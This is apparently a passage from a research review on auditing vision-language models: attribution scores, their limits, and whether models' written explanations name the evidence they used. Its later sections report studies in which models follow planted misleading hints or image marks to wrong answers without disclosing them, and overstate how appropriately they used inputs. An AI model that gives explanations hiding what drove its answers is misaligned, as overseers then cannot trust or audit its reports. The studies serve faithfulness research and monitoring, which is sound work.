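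Removing one input at a time isn't enough either, since in the redundant case it would suggest that neither input matters. Liang and colleagues trained a range of models and then withheld one modality. Accuracy fell more when that modality provided more unique information (a correlation of 0.8), but it also fell in some models where the modality provided almost none. In those models, the size of the fall correlated with synergy (0.73) but hardly at all with redundancy (0.01). A large D_image can therefore mean either that the image supports the claim by itself or that it does so only in combination with the text.

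Some tools nevertheless report only contributions. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) criticises MM-SHAP, a widely cited Shapley-based measure, for giving each modality's overall proportion and discarding the interactions. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of input parts, which has no term for interactions. A little evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing interactions. In the *MultiViz* study, Liang and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's answers on VQA 2.0. Those who saw only the importance of parts within each modality were right 55% of the time, compared with 65% for those who also saw the interactions, but each group had only three people.

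All of these numbers also depend on what "removing" means, because some value has to replace the missing input. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common choices. One uses values that usually accompany the rest of the input, and the other picks values without regard to the rest. If a wrapped present is removed from an image of a party table, the first choice might well fill the gap with another wrapped present, and D would be close to zero. Filling it with a grey rectangle or an opened present could make D much larger.

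### A norm that is not in the input

In the gift example, the present and the norm act together. If an auditor could erase the norm from the weights, the three D values might all be 4, as in the synergistic case, and the present and the norm would get 2 points each. But masking works only on the input, so the auditor can remove the present but not the norm. Because the scores have to add up to the total fall, the present gets all 4 points, including the norm's share.

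A heat map of these scores would show a bright patch over the box. The patch would look like strong evidence that the model based its claim on the photograph, and a reader couldn't tell from the map that the claim fails in Jakarta. Even a perfectly accurate heat map would have this problem, because it can't display an assumption that isn't in the input.

Writing the norm into the prompt lets an auditor score it, but the score can mislead. Suppose the auditor adds "Hosts here open gifts at once" when the model already assumes this. Removing the sentence then changes nothing, so it scores zero even though the claim depends on the norm. Adding the opposite norm, "Hosts here open gifts after the guests leave", is more informative. If the claim then becomes much less likely, it is at least sensitive to customs about opening gifts.

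Scores can also go to inputs that aren't evidence for the claim. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values among many methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts but can help it correct another input. For example, the lighting in the room might help a model tell wrapping paper from a shiny box. The lighting could then get a high score, although it isn't evidence about the host.

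### A limit on complete and linear scores

In practice, attribution methods divide an input into many parts and score each one, but a finer division may not make the scores more informative. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image or an average over many images. A method is linear if, whenever a model's output is a sum of simpler functions, each part's score is the sum of its scores from those functions. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each part along a path from the baseline to the input.

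The theorem also requires that the range of possible models be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the question be about how the model behaves near the given input. Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result than random guessing. That is, if a rule detects some behaviour in at least a fraction p of cases for every model that has it, then for some model without the behaviour it raises a false alarm in at least a fraction p of cases.

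A constructed example with a single input part shows why. The part is the amount of wrapping left on the present, and the baseline is a fully opened present. The numbers are log-probabilities of "The host did not like the gift".

| Wrapping left on the present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −11 | −11 |
| Half | −8.5 | −4 |
| All | −6 | −6 |

With only one part, completeness fixes its score at −6 − (−11) = 5 for both models. But tearing off a little of the paper makes the claim less likely in model A and more likely in model B, where a half-opened present is a worse sign than an untouched one. No rule based on this score alone can tell the two models apart, because the score measures the difference from a distant baseline and the question is about small changes.

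This worst-case result shows that the scores come with no guarantee, but they do not necessarily mislead for every trained model. An auditor who knew that a model's curves were nearly straight could learn a good deal from the scores. One response is to give up the completeness requirement. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but argues that completeness is too restrictive.

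Redundancy also limits feature rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. When batik shirts always accompany unopened presents, one model may rely on the shirt and another on the present. A faithful ranking then has to differ between the two models, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. This matters less to an auditor who checks only one fixed model.

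Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining a narrow question and testing it directly by running the model repeatedly. For example, the auditor can edit the photograph to remove a little of the paper and compare the log-probabilities before and after the edit. This can take many runs, but the result doesn't depend on what the model does at a distant baseline.

The three D values are direct tests of this kind. Each is the effect of one specific removal, and they become ambiguous only when the Shapley formula combines them into shares. Removing every combination of k parts takes 2ᵏ − 1 measurements, which is 1,023 for ten parts and more than 10¹⁷³ for the 576 patches of a typical image. So the auditor has to decide beforehand which few observations and norms to vary, and may never test a norm that seems too obvious to write down.

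## How well do attribution scores find the image regions and words behind an answer?

Nobody can run a model on every combination of 576 patches, so attribution methods estimate the importance of each patch and word with less computation. Some use the model's attention weights. Others calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, or pass the output score backwards through the layers. A third group removes parts of the input and runs the model again. All of them score each part of the input, and the scores are often shown as a heat map, but they measure different things.

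### Attention weights

In each attention step, position j gives a weight α(j, i) to every position i that it can receive information from, and these weights add up to 1. The model then computes

attention update at j = Σ α(j, i) f(i),

where f(i) is a vector calculated from position i. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and adds the results. An attention map displays only the weights, which cost almost nothing to collect because the model computes them anyway.

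Attention weights don't account for the contents of the vectors they multiply. Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.6 to the patch with the ribbon and 0.1 to the one with the host's face. If the ribbon's vector has length 0.1 and the face's has length 5, the ribbon adds a vector of length 0.06 to the update and the face adds one of length 0.5. A map of the weights would show the ribbon as six times as important as the face, although the ribbon contributed about an eighth as much.

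Attention weights also can't be negative, so they don't show when an input lowers a score. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) describes a model that scores how well a caption fits a photograph of a phone. The wrong word "keyboard" lowered the score, as it should, an effect that attention weights would miss. At the party, a smile on the host's face should make "The host did not like the gift" less likely, but an attention map can't show whether the smile supports the claim or counts against it.

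By the later layers, the vector at the ribbon's position also contains information from other patches. Attention rollout tries to correct for this. It averages the heads' attention weights in each layer, adds a term for the information that each position keeps from the layer before, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. This tracks the mixing between positions better than a single layer's weights do, but it still doesn't account for the vectors' contents and signs.

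### Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient measures how fast the model's score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients can miss evidence when the image contains more than enough of it. If seven candles make the model almost certain that a child is turning seven, dimming one slightly will hardly change the score, so the candles get gradients close to zero.

Researchers have proposed many variants. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients includes a similar multiplication. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which tends to produce clean, sharp maps.

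Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. If a value of 4 came from contributions of 3 and 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. AttnLRP extends this method to attention. It needs one backward pass for each output token it explains, so long answers take a lot of computation. The rules for dividing relevance are partly a matter of choice, and different rules can give different relevance maps for the same answer.

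### Do the maps depend on the model?

An ordinary edge detector could draw a sharp, convincing outline around the present without any knowledge of the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a model to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a normal model. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

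Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps resembled the edge detector's. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values, which keeps the bird's shape in the map, so someone who only looked at the map could mistake it for a sensible explanation.

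Later work made these tests look less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a map of random noise does very well on the weight test, because two samples of noise never look alike. They also found that guided backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation, which did badly on that test, clearly beat plain gradients at finding regions whose removal changed the output. These methods did badly partly because the test scrambles the upper layers but leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect later layers, and an accurate map should still show it as irrelevant after the scrambling.

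Binder and colleagues still accept that a good map should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. A method that gives the same map for a fully random network has a serious problem, but a moderate change is hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

Recent results also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after researchers randomized all the weights, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *FedXCrop* (2026), which classifies crop diseases from photographs, uses rank correlation instead. After researchers randomized its final classifier, SmoothGrad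 maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. These studies tested image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about models that write sentences.

### Removing parts of the input

The most direct method is to cover one region, run the model again and record how far the probability of the answer falls. This measures an actual effect on the output, and it works on models with secret weights if they report probabilities. But covering one thing at a time misses redundant evidence, as in the example of the candles and the written age.

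Methods that remove several parts at once can catch some effects that removing one part at a time misses. RISE covers random sets of regions and scores each region by how well the model does when that region is visible. ReAGent replaces words with plausible alternatives from another language model and updates the words' scores based on how the probability of the answer changes. These methods need many runs of the model, and random sampling adds noise to the scores.

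Removal can also test maps that other methods produced. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard tests, insertion and deletion, in 2018. Yuan and colleagues use a version for vision-language models that begins by generating one response and keeping its wording fixed. For any edited input, they calculate

f = exp[(1/n) Σ log P(token t | edited input, earlier tokens)],

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's n tokens. They rank the patches and prompt words by attribution score and split them into up to 20 groups. The deletion test removes the groups from highest to lowest, blurring patches and replacing words with a blank token. The insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the groups in the same order.

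The result is the area under the curve of f, rescaled so that the original input gives 1 and the fully edited input gives 0. With four groups, a deletion curve of 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0 has an area of 0.24. A worse ranking that puts the most important group third might give a curve of 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0, with an area of 0.66. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The edited inputs are unlike the ones the model trained on. If half of a photograph's patches are blank, the response may become less likely because the image is strange, whatever the missing patches showed. Binder and colleagues use blurring because it stays closer to real photographs. But blurring leaves colours and rough shapes, so a model might still recognise a blurred present, and the test would then understate the present's importance.

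Papers run these tests differently. *Saliency-R1* (2026) restores pixels onto a blank canvas. *READ* (2026), which works on video, runs the tests two ways, replacing the removed regions with the clip's average or cutting out their tokens. This at least reveals whether a ranking depends on the kind of removal. Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better. *DEX-AR* (2026) measures how surprising the response becomes, so a higher deletion score is better there, and its numbers can't be compared with those of Yuan and colleagues.

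The tests also use only the order of the scores. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), this penalises maps that spread their scores over many words, because a little noise can swap words with similar scores. The paper uses this to explain its own method's weak insertion results, so its judgement is not neutral, but the mechanism is plausible.

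### VTRACE: following evidence through the reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before their answer, which creates a problem for all these methods. The model may use the photograph to write "the present is still wrapped" and then use mainly those words to write its conclusion. A method that considers only direct influence on the conclusion will attribute it mostly to the written reasoning and very little to the part of the photograph showing the present.

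Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, tries to pass this credit back to the input. It works with tokens, whereas attribution graphs trace influence between features inside the model.

The first step scores every pair of tokens. For a source i and a later token j, VTRACE starts with f(i), the vector that i contributes through attention. Vectors from image patches share a large component, as do vectors from words, so VTRACE subtracts the average for the source's modality. If the ribbon contributes (5, 1) and the wall behind it contributes (5, −1), the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

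Let f̃(i) be what remains and Δ(j) the whole attention update at j. The score is

W(i, j) = average over layers of [Σ α(j, i) f̃(i)·Δ(j)]₊ / |Δ(j)|,

where the sum runs over the attention heads and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The score is high if j gives weight to i and the distinctive part of i's vector points the same way as the update. This fixes one weakness of attention maps by including the vectors' contents. It doesn't fix the problem with signs, because a smile that counted against the claim would get zero. Nor does it cover the feed-forward updates, through which stored knowledge can also enter.

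The second step adds up all the paths from one token to another. VTRACE divides the scores by the largest one, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies by a path weight γ for every step along a path:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

Here W is the table of rescaled scores and I is the identity matrix. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no path can loop and the series ends. The expression on the right gives the exact total without listing the paths.

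A chain of three tokens, with invented scores, shows the effect. Let the score from the patch with the present to a reasoning word such as "wrapped" be 0.8, from that word to the answer 1.0, and from the patch straight to the answer 0.05. With γ = 0.5, the two paths from the patch to the answer contribute:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Patch → answer | 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.025 |
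| Patch → reasoning → answer | 0.5² × 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.200 |
| Total | | 0.225 |

The total is nine times the direct score. With γ = 1, Yuan and colleagues' default, the direct path would contribute 0.05 and the indirect path 0.8, so the choice of γ matters a good deal.

VTRACE scores each token by multiplying its total influence on the answer by 1 plus the total influence it receives from earlier tokens. This gives tokens credit for passing information on. In the experiments the question comes after the image, so a word like "party" could score highly partly because information from the photograph passed through it. A high score for a word therefore may not mean that the word itself mattered.

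The third step puts the image and text scores on a common scale. VTRACE uses Shapley values to calculate the image's share of the fall in the response's log-probability after masking. It then multiplies all the image scores by one number so that they make up the same share of the total score. For example, if the image scores add up to 2, the text scores add up to 8 and the image's share is one half, VTRACE multiplies each image score by 4. The ranking of the image patches stays the same.

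One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a police officer in a cap, where the evidence reaches the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. The cap ranked 51st when scored by the strongest single path and 2nd when scored by the sum over all paths. In a broader measurement, the image's share of the answer's credit also rose as longer paths were counted, from 0.7% for direct influence alone to 6.2% for paths of up to eight steps and 8.5% for all paths.

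A larger share for the image isn't necessarily a more accurate one, so the removal tests matter more. Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six benchmarks of visual reasoning. These are average scores for Qwen3-VL-8B in the joint setting, where patches and words compete in one ranking, for VTRACE and four of the seven:

| Method | Main source of the scores | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
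|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Replacing input tokens | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance propagation | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| FlashTrace | A limited number of reasoning steps | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| VTRACE | All paths through the reasoning | 0.61 | 0.18 |

VTRACE raised the insertion score by 7.1% and lowered the deletion score by 18.0% compared with the strongest baseline on each benchmark. When only patches were ranked against each other, the improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%. The advantage mostly held for three other models, with a few narrow losses. For example, attention rollout had a slightly better insertion score with InternVL3.5-8B on one set of puzzles.

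The sum over paths seems to matter most. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered the joint insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470 and raised the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Removing the rescaling made much less difference, with scores of 0.602 and 0.200. This is reassuring because the rescaling and the test both use the same kind of quantity, the fall in the response's likelihood after masking, which could have given VTRACE an unfair advantage.

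Even the best rankings capture only part of what the model uses. Yuan and colleagues blurred each patch of four photographs in turn to measure its effect, then calculated how much of the total effect came from each method's top 20% of patches. VTRACE did best on two photographs, where its patches captured 50% and 42% of the effect, compared with 46% and 35% for the best baseline. It tied on the third and did worse on the fourth.

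These results are also about whole responses, whereas an auditor usually wants to trace one claim. VTRACE can score a single claim, but the main tests average over every token of the reasoning and the answer. Because the wording stays fixed, each token's probability still depends on the words before it. If the response says early on that the present is wrapped, "The host did not like the gift" may remain likely after the present is removed from the photograph, and the probability would fall mostly in the earlier sentence. To test the claim properly, the auditor would also have to remove that sentence or let the model write its reasoning again.

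A fall in likelihood shows that the model relied on a region, not that the region justifies the claim. VTRACE works about as well when the model is wrong, with an average joint insertion score of 0.626 for correct answers and 0.640 for incorrect ones. The wrapped present could correctly rank first without being evidence of dislike.

### How much comes from the image and how much from the text?

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether the model used the image at all. One test is to remove the image and measure how much accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this test fails on examples the model already gets wrong, because accuracy on them can't fall any further, even if the model relied heavily on the image and misread it.

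Their measure, MM-SHAP, uses the probability of the model's output and ignores whether it is correct. It masks random sets of tokens to estimate a Shapley value φ for each patch and word, then calculates

text share = Σ|φ| over words / Σ|φ| over words and patches.

Because the measure uses absolute values, evidence for and against a claim doesn't cancel. Suppose the wrapped present has a value of +3, the host's smile −3 and the words together 2. The image's share is 6/8, or 75%, although its net effect is zero. The share therefore shows how active the image was in the calculation, not whether it supported the claim. It also depends on the patch size, because one patch containing both the present and the smile could get a value of zero. Parcalabescu and Frank choose the patch size so that the image and the text have roughly equal numbers of tokens.

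The six models tested were older designs that score or classify image-text pairs. On VALSE, a benchmark of subtly wrong captions, the average text share was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or images, and these results suggest that the answer depends on the model. The text share is also a poor indicator of performance. When the counting questions changed so that guessing small numbers no longer worked, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69% to 43%, but its text share only moved from 47% to 46%.

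Different measures can disagree about the same model. On questions about photographs, LXMERT's accuracy was 72.5% with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the text, which makes text look more important. MM-SHAP gave a text share of 51.5%, close to even. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the accuracy figures mostly reflect the task, since the wording of a question like "How many…?" narrows down the answer. That seems right, but MM-SHAP masks the question too, so some of its text share must also reflect the model's need for the question.

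In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended the measure to four 7-billion-parameter models that generate text. Text contributed more than the image in every task. This doesn't mean that the models answered from stored knowledge, because masking the input can't remove that knowledge.

LEMON, by Qin and colleagues, is designed to give both modality shares and individual scores with less computation. To fit its weighted sum, it masks random combinations of image regions and words or phrases, and gives more weight to masked inputs that are close to the original. A penalty pushes the coefficients of unimportant parts, and of whole modalities if possible, towards zero. The size of each remaining coefficient is that part's score, and adding up the sizes within each modality gives its share.

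For CLIP, LEMON needed about 2,700 model runs per explanation, compared with 96,000 for MM-SHAP, but this reduced the time only from 9.8 seconds to 7.5. On a deletion test, where higher is better, LEMON averaged 1.10 and MM-SHAP 0.76. DIME, a slower method that separates each modality's own contribution from interactions between modalities, averaged 1.28. The scores varied so much between examples, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 2.9, that these averages are a poor guide to any single explanation. Repeated runs of LEMON on the same input gave somewhat different rankings, with a correlation of 0.68 for CLIP and 0.60 for LXMERT.

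Qin and colleagues also tried LEMON on a medical model that combines a chest X-ray with clinical notes and vital signs. Across 24 predictions, the image received 68% of the attribution on average, the notes 26% and the vital signs 6%. Radiologists had marked the relevant areas on these X-rays, so the image scores could be compared with their markings. The eight highest-scoring regions covered a median of 97% of the marked area, but only about 41% of their score lay inside it. The overlap alone doesn't show whether the rest may be an error by LEMON or may reflect the model's use of parts of the X-ray that the radiologists considered irrelevant.

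## Can a model's own explanation be trusted to name its evidence?

Attribution scores take work to compute and interpret, but a model will explain its answer in plain words if asked, and often writes out its reasoning before answering. To test whether this text reports what influenced the answer, researchers plant an influence so that they know at least one in advance.

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, correctly reported that an eight-sided shape was purple. When the researchers added a text hint in favour of red, the model described the shape as red in its reasoning and chose red, without mentioning the hint. Marks on the image that pointed to red had the same effect.

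### What a planted cue can show

Researchers usually test this by asking each question twice, once with a cue pointing to the right answer and once with a cue pointing to a wrong one. If the model's answer changes with the cue, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

Some answers change for other reasons, such as chance or small differences in wording. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore compare two counts. Let a be the number of questions that a model gets right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, and b the number with the opposite pattern. They calculate

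χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

and study only cues whose effect is statistically significant, which requires a value above about 3.84. If a = 40 and b = 10, the value is 18, so the cue clearly matters. But chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so roughly ten of the 40 changes may also be noise. In those cases the explanation had no influence to report.

An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer, but the written reasoning may still have helped produce that answer. For example, the hint about the purple shape may have made the model write "red" in its reasoning, which then led it to choose red.

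A mention establishes less, since it shows only that the explanation named one influence on one answer. The explanation may have left out others, and the model may be less likely to mention influences that nobody planted. If the cue doesn't change the answer, the test provides little evidence whether or not the explanation mentions the cue.

### Cues in the text and cues in the image

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. Each text cue had a rough counterpart in the image.

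| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an option | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around an option | A thicker box around an object |
| The order of the options | The left-right positions of the objects |

Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each explanation relied on the cue, mentioned it but discarded it, or didn't mention it. Only explanations that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

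Four of the twelve models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. These four reported relying on a cue much more often than the other eight, which almost never did, however much the cue affected their accuracy. The four reported text cues more often than image cues, and hints more often than asterisks. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the positions of the objects. The rates for o4-mini may be slightly too low because OpenAI provides only a summary of its reasoning.

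Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two sets of photographs in which the cue was already part of the picture. In one, models classified birds as land birds or water birds, and the background was a useful but sometimes misleading cue. Models reported relying on the background in 41% to 94% of their explanations, depending on the model. In the other set, models judged whether celebrities were blond. Gender was the misleading cue, because more of the women than the men were blond, and models reported relying on it in at most 1% of their explanations.

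The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a habitat sounds like a reasonable clue to a bird's species, while gender doesn't sound like a reasonable way to judge hair colour, but they say they have no theory to explain it. The difference could also be partly due to how strongly each cue affected the models' answers. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 7 to 64 percentage points, whereas gender lowered it by 2 to 10 points in 11 models and not at all in the twelfth. If gender changed only a few answers, even faithful explanations would rarely cite it.

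It is also unclear whether placing a cue in the image makes a model less likely to mention it. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested misleading hints, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B," in either the prompt or the image. For most hints, placement made little difference to the hint's effect or to how well a second model could detect that effect from the written reasoning. How obvious a cue is may therefore matter more than its placement.

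The second model also did better when its instructions mentioned a possible hint. It could then often detect the hint's influence in models trained to write long reasoning. When the instructions asked only whether the answer relied on text or on the image, it did worse with these models, because their reasoning often presented the hinted answer as something visible in the picture. An auditor looking for a cultural assumption has a harder task, because they usually don't know which assumption to look for.

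### Mentioning a cue without resisting it

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether a model that mentions a misleading cue is also better at resisting it. They used 50 coloured-shape scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without any cues. They first marked a wrong answer on the image, then added a text hint for the same wrong answer.

| | Image mark only | Image mark and text hint |
|---|---|---|
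| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Did so without mentioning any cue | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Did so without mentioning the image mark | 40 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

The model made more errors and left out the image mark as often as before, although the second row alone suggests that it disclosed its influences much more often. In 35 of the 49 errors with both cues, the explanation mentioned only the text hint. A score that counts any mention as a success would miss this omission.

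Asking for more disclosure didn't reliably help either. With an instruction to describe the visual evidence and mention any cues before answering, the model's silent errors on 40 matched scenes fell from six to none, but it still chose the wrong answer in 39. On 65 recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83% to 95% with the same instruction.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran smaller tests on recent closed models from three companies, using both cues. The table shows how often each model chose the suggested wrong answer and, in brackets, how often it did so without mentioning the cue.

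| Model | Coloured shapes | Recoloured photographs | Art style and visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 12 of 34 (6) | 0 of 48 | 19 of 22 (19) |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 15 of 36 (2) | 2 of 49 (0) | 19 of 21 (4) |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 20 of 42 (0) | not tested | not tested |

The newer models still followed misleading cues, sometimes without mentioning them, but the results depended heavily on the task. The GPT model never followed the cues on recoloured photographs, but it followed them without mentioning them in 19 of 22 questions about style and similarity. The samples are too small to rank the models, and the tests didn't include the companies' largest models.

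### Corrupting the steps of the reasoning

Some models alternate written reasoning with crops, enlarged pieces of the image that they select with a zoom tool. A crop of the wrapped present would look like a direct record of the evidence. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether answers depend on such crops. They either inserted mistakes into the written steps and kept the crops, or kept the written steps and replaced the crops with pieces from the wrong part of the image.

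The experiment tested two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on a benchmark about small details in large photographs. Mistakes in the text lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, while wrong crops lowered it by 1.1. The same changes lowered Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy by 8.2 and 1.6 points. The effects of the wrong crops were too small to distinguish from chance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the written steps, which were kept fixed, may already have described what the original crops showed.

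The two kinds of corruption also differed in strength. The inserted mistakes pointed to a wrong answer option, while a wrong crop usually just showed something irrelevant. An experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues suggests how much this difference could matter. They gave 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, along with different texts to continue from.

| Text supplied to the model | Correct answers |
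|---|---|
| Its reasoning from the version with cues | 3 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the version without cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only its answer from the version without cues | 38 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the version without cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The answer alone worked better than the full reasoning, and the reasoning without the answer hardly helped. So a model can be very sensitive to its written reasoning simply because the text contains an answer to copy.

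There is separate evidence that the crops were often poor. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that they supported the answer in 50% of cases for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues blame the reward used in training, which encouraged the models to include crops but didn't check what the crops showed. Their remedy changes the reward to

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × s × m.

Here s is 1 if another model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 if it can't. The factor m is the average amount of image data in the crops across several attempts at the same question, divided by the amount in this attempt. Smaller crops increase m. Without this factor, a model could earn the bonus by selecting the whole image.

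The crops from a model trained in this way supported the answer in 61% of cases. Wrong crops lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8. Both effects were about twice as large as for Pixel-Reasoner, so the text still had about five times the effect of the crops. The training gave auditors better crops to inspect, but it didn't make the answers depend more on the crops relative to the text.

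Some of the newest models may rely less on what they have already written. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), models wrote down a correct spatial relation and were then shown a new image that contradicted it. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image. Open models followed their earlier text, as did Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4. Part of the difference may be that these last three ran with reasoning switched off, while Claude and GPT could reason again before answering.

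### Stated and measured reliance

A model's explanation can also include numbers for how much it relied on each input. *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* (Zhao, Yue and Wang, 2026) compares such numbers with the results of removing the inputs. The study had three open models diagnose problems in simulated power grids from the network's layout, its measurements and an incident report. All three inputs were given as text records, so the study is only indirect evidence about photographs.

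If removing input i changes the answer by δᵢ, that input's measured share is δᵢ / Σδ. Suppose a model's stated reliance is 70% on the layout, 20% on the measurements and 10% on the report. If removing each in turn changes the answer by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the measured shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. The cosine similarity between the stated and measured shares, which would be 1 if they matched exactly, is 0.49.

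Before the test, the researchers also set an engineering standard for how much each input should matter in each task. They then used cases in which the incident report offered a shortcut or conflicted with the other inputs. The shares the models stated were closer to this standard than the measured shares were, by an average of 0.024 in similarity (95% interval 0.011 to 0.036), so the models' statements made their use of evidence look slightly more appropriate than it was.

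The gap is small, but cosine similarity can be high even when shares differ considerably. For example, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have a similarity of 0.97 with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. Zhao, Yue and Wang also define a measure that compares stated and measured shares directly, but they don't report its values.

Like attribution scores, stated shares leave out anything that isn't an input, such as a cultural norm. A model could correctly state that its claim about the host relied 80% on the photograph and 20% on the question, and the norm would still get no share.

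### An explanation that names the present but omits the norm

The explanation "The present is still wrapped, which suggests that the host was not interested in it" passes the test if removing the present from the photograph makes the model much less likely to claim that the host was not interested, because the explanation names the object that mattered. But it leaves out the belief that hosts open gifts at once, and a reader who shares that belief may not notice the omission.

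If the auditor asks the model which custom it assumed, the model might write "hosts usually open gifts on receipt" because that sentence connects the gift to the claim, whether or not it had relied on that custom. The VideoNorms benchmark asks models to cite evidence for their judgments about norms, and that evidence calls for the same caution.

Even an unreliable explanation can be useful as a hypothesis, because it gives the auditor a specific object to test instead of 576 image patches. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (Menzat, Süss and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each of several thousand photographs and measured how much eight open models' answer probabilities shifted. They then calculated how strongly the size of the shift correlated with whether the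 explanation mentioned the object.

On the two datasets, the average correlation was 0.20 and 0.13 when the models wrote the explanation before the answer, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they wrote it afterwards. So if an explanation mentions an object, that is weak evidence that the object affected the answer.

The difference between explaining first and answering first may partly reflect noise. As a control, Menzat and colleagues ran 500 photographs through the editor with instructions to preserve the content. For the one model they checked, these edits shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average when the explanation came first, compared with 0.138 for removing an object. When the answer came first, the figures were 0.035 and 0.096. Without the control, an auditor could attribute to the object a shift that the editing caused.

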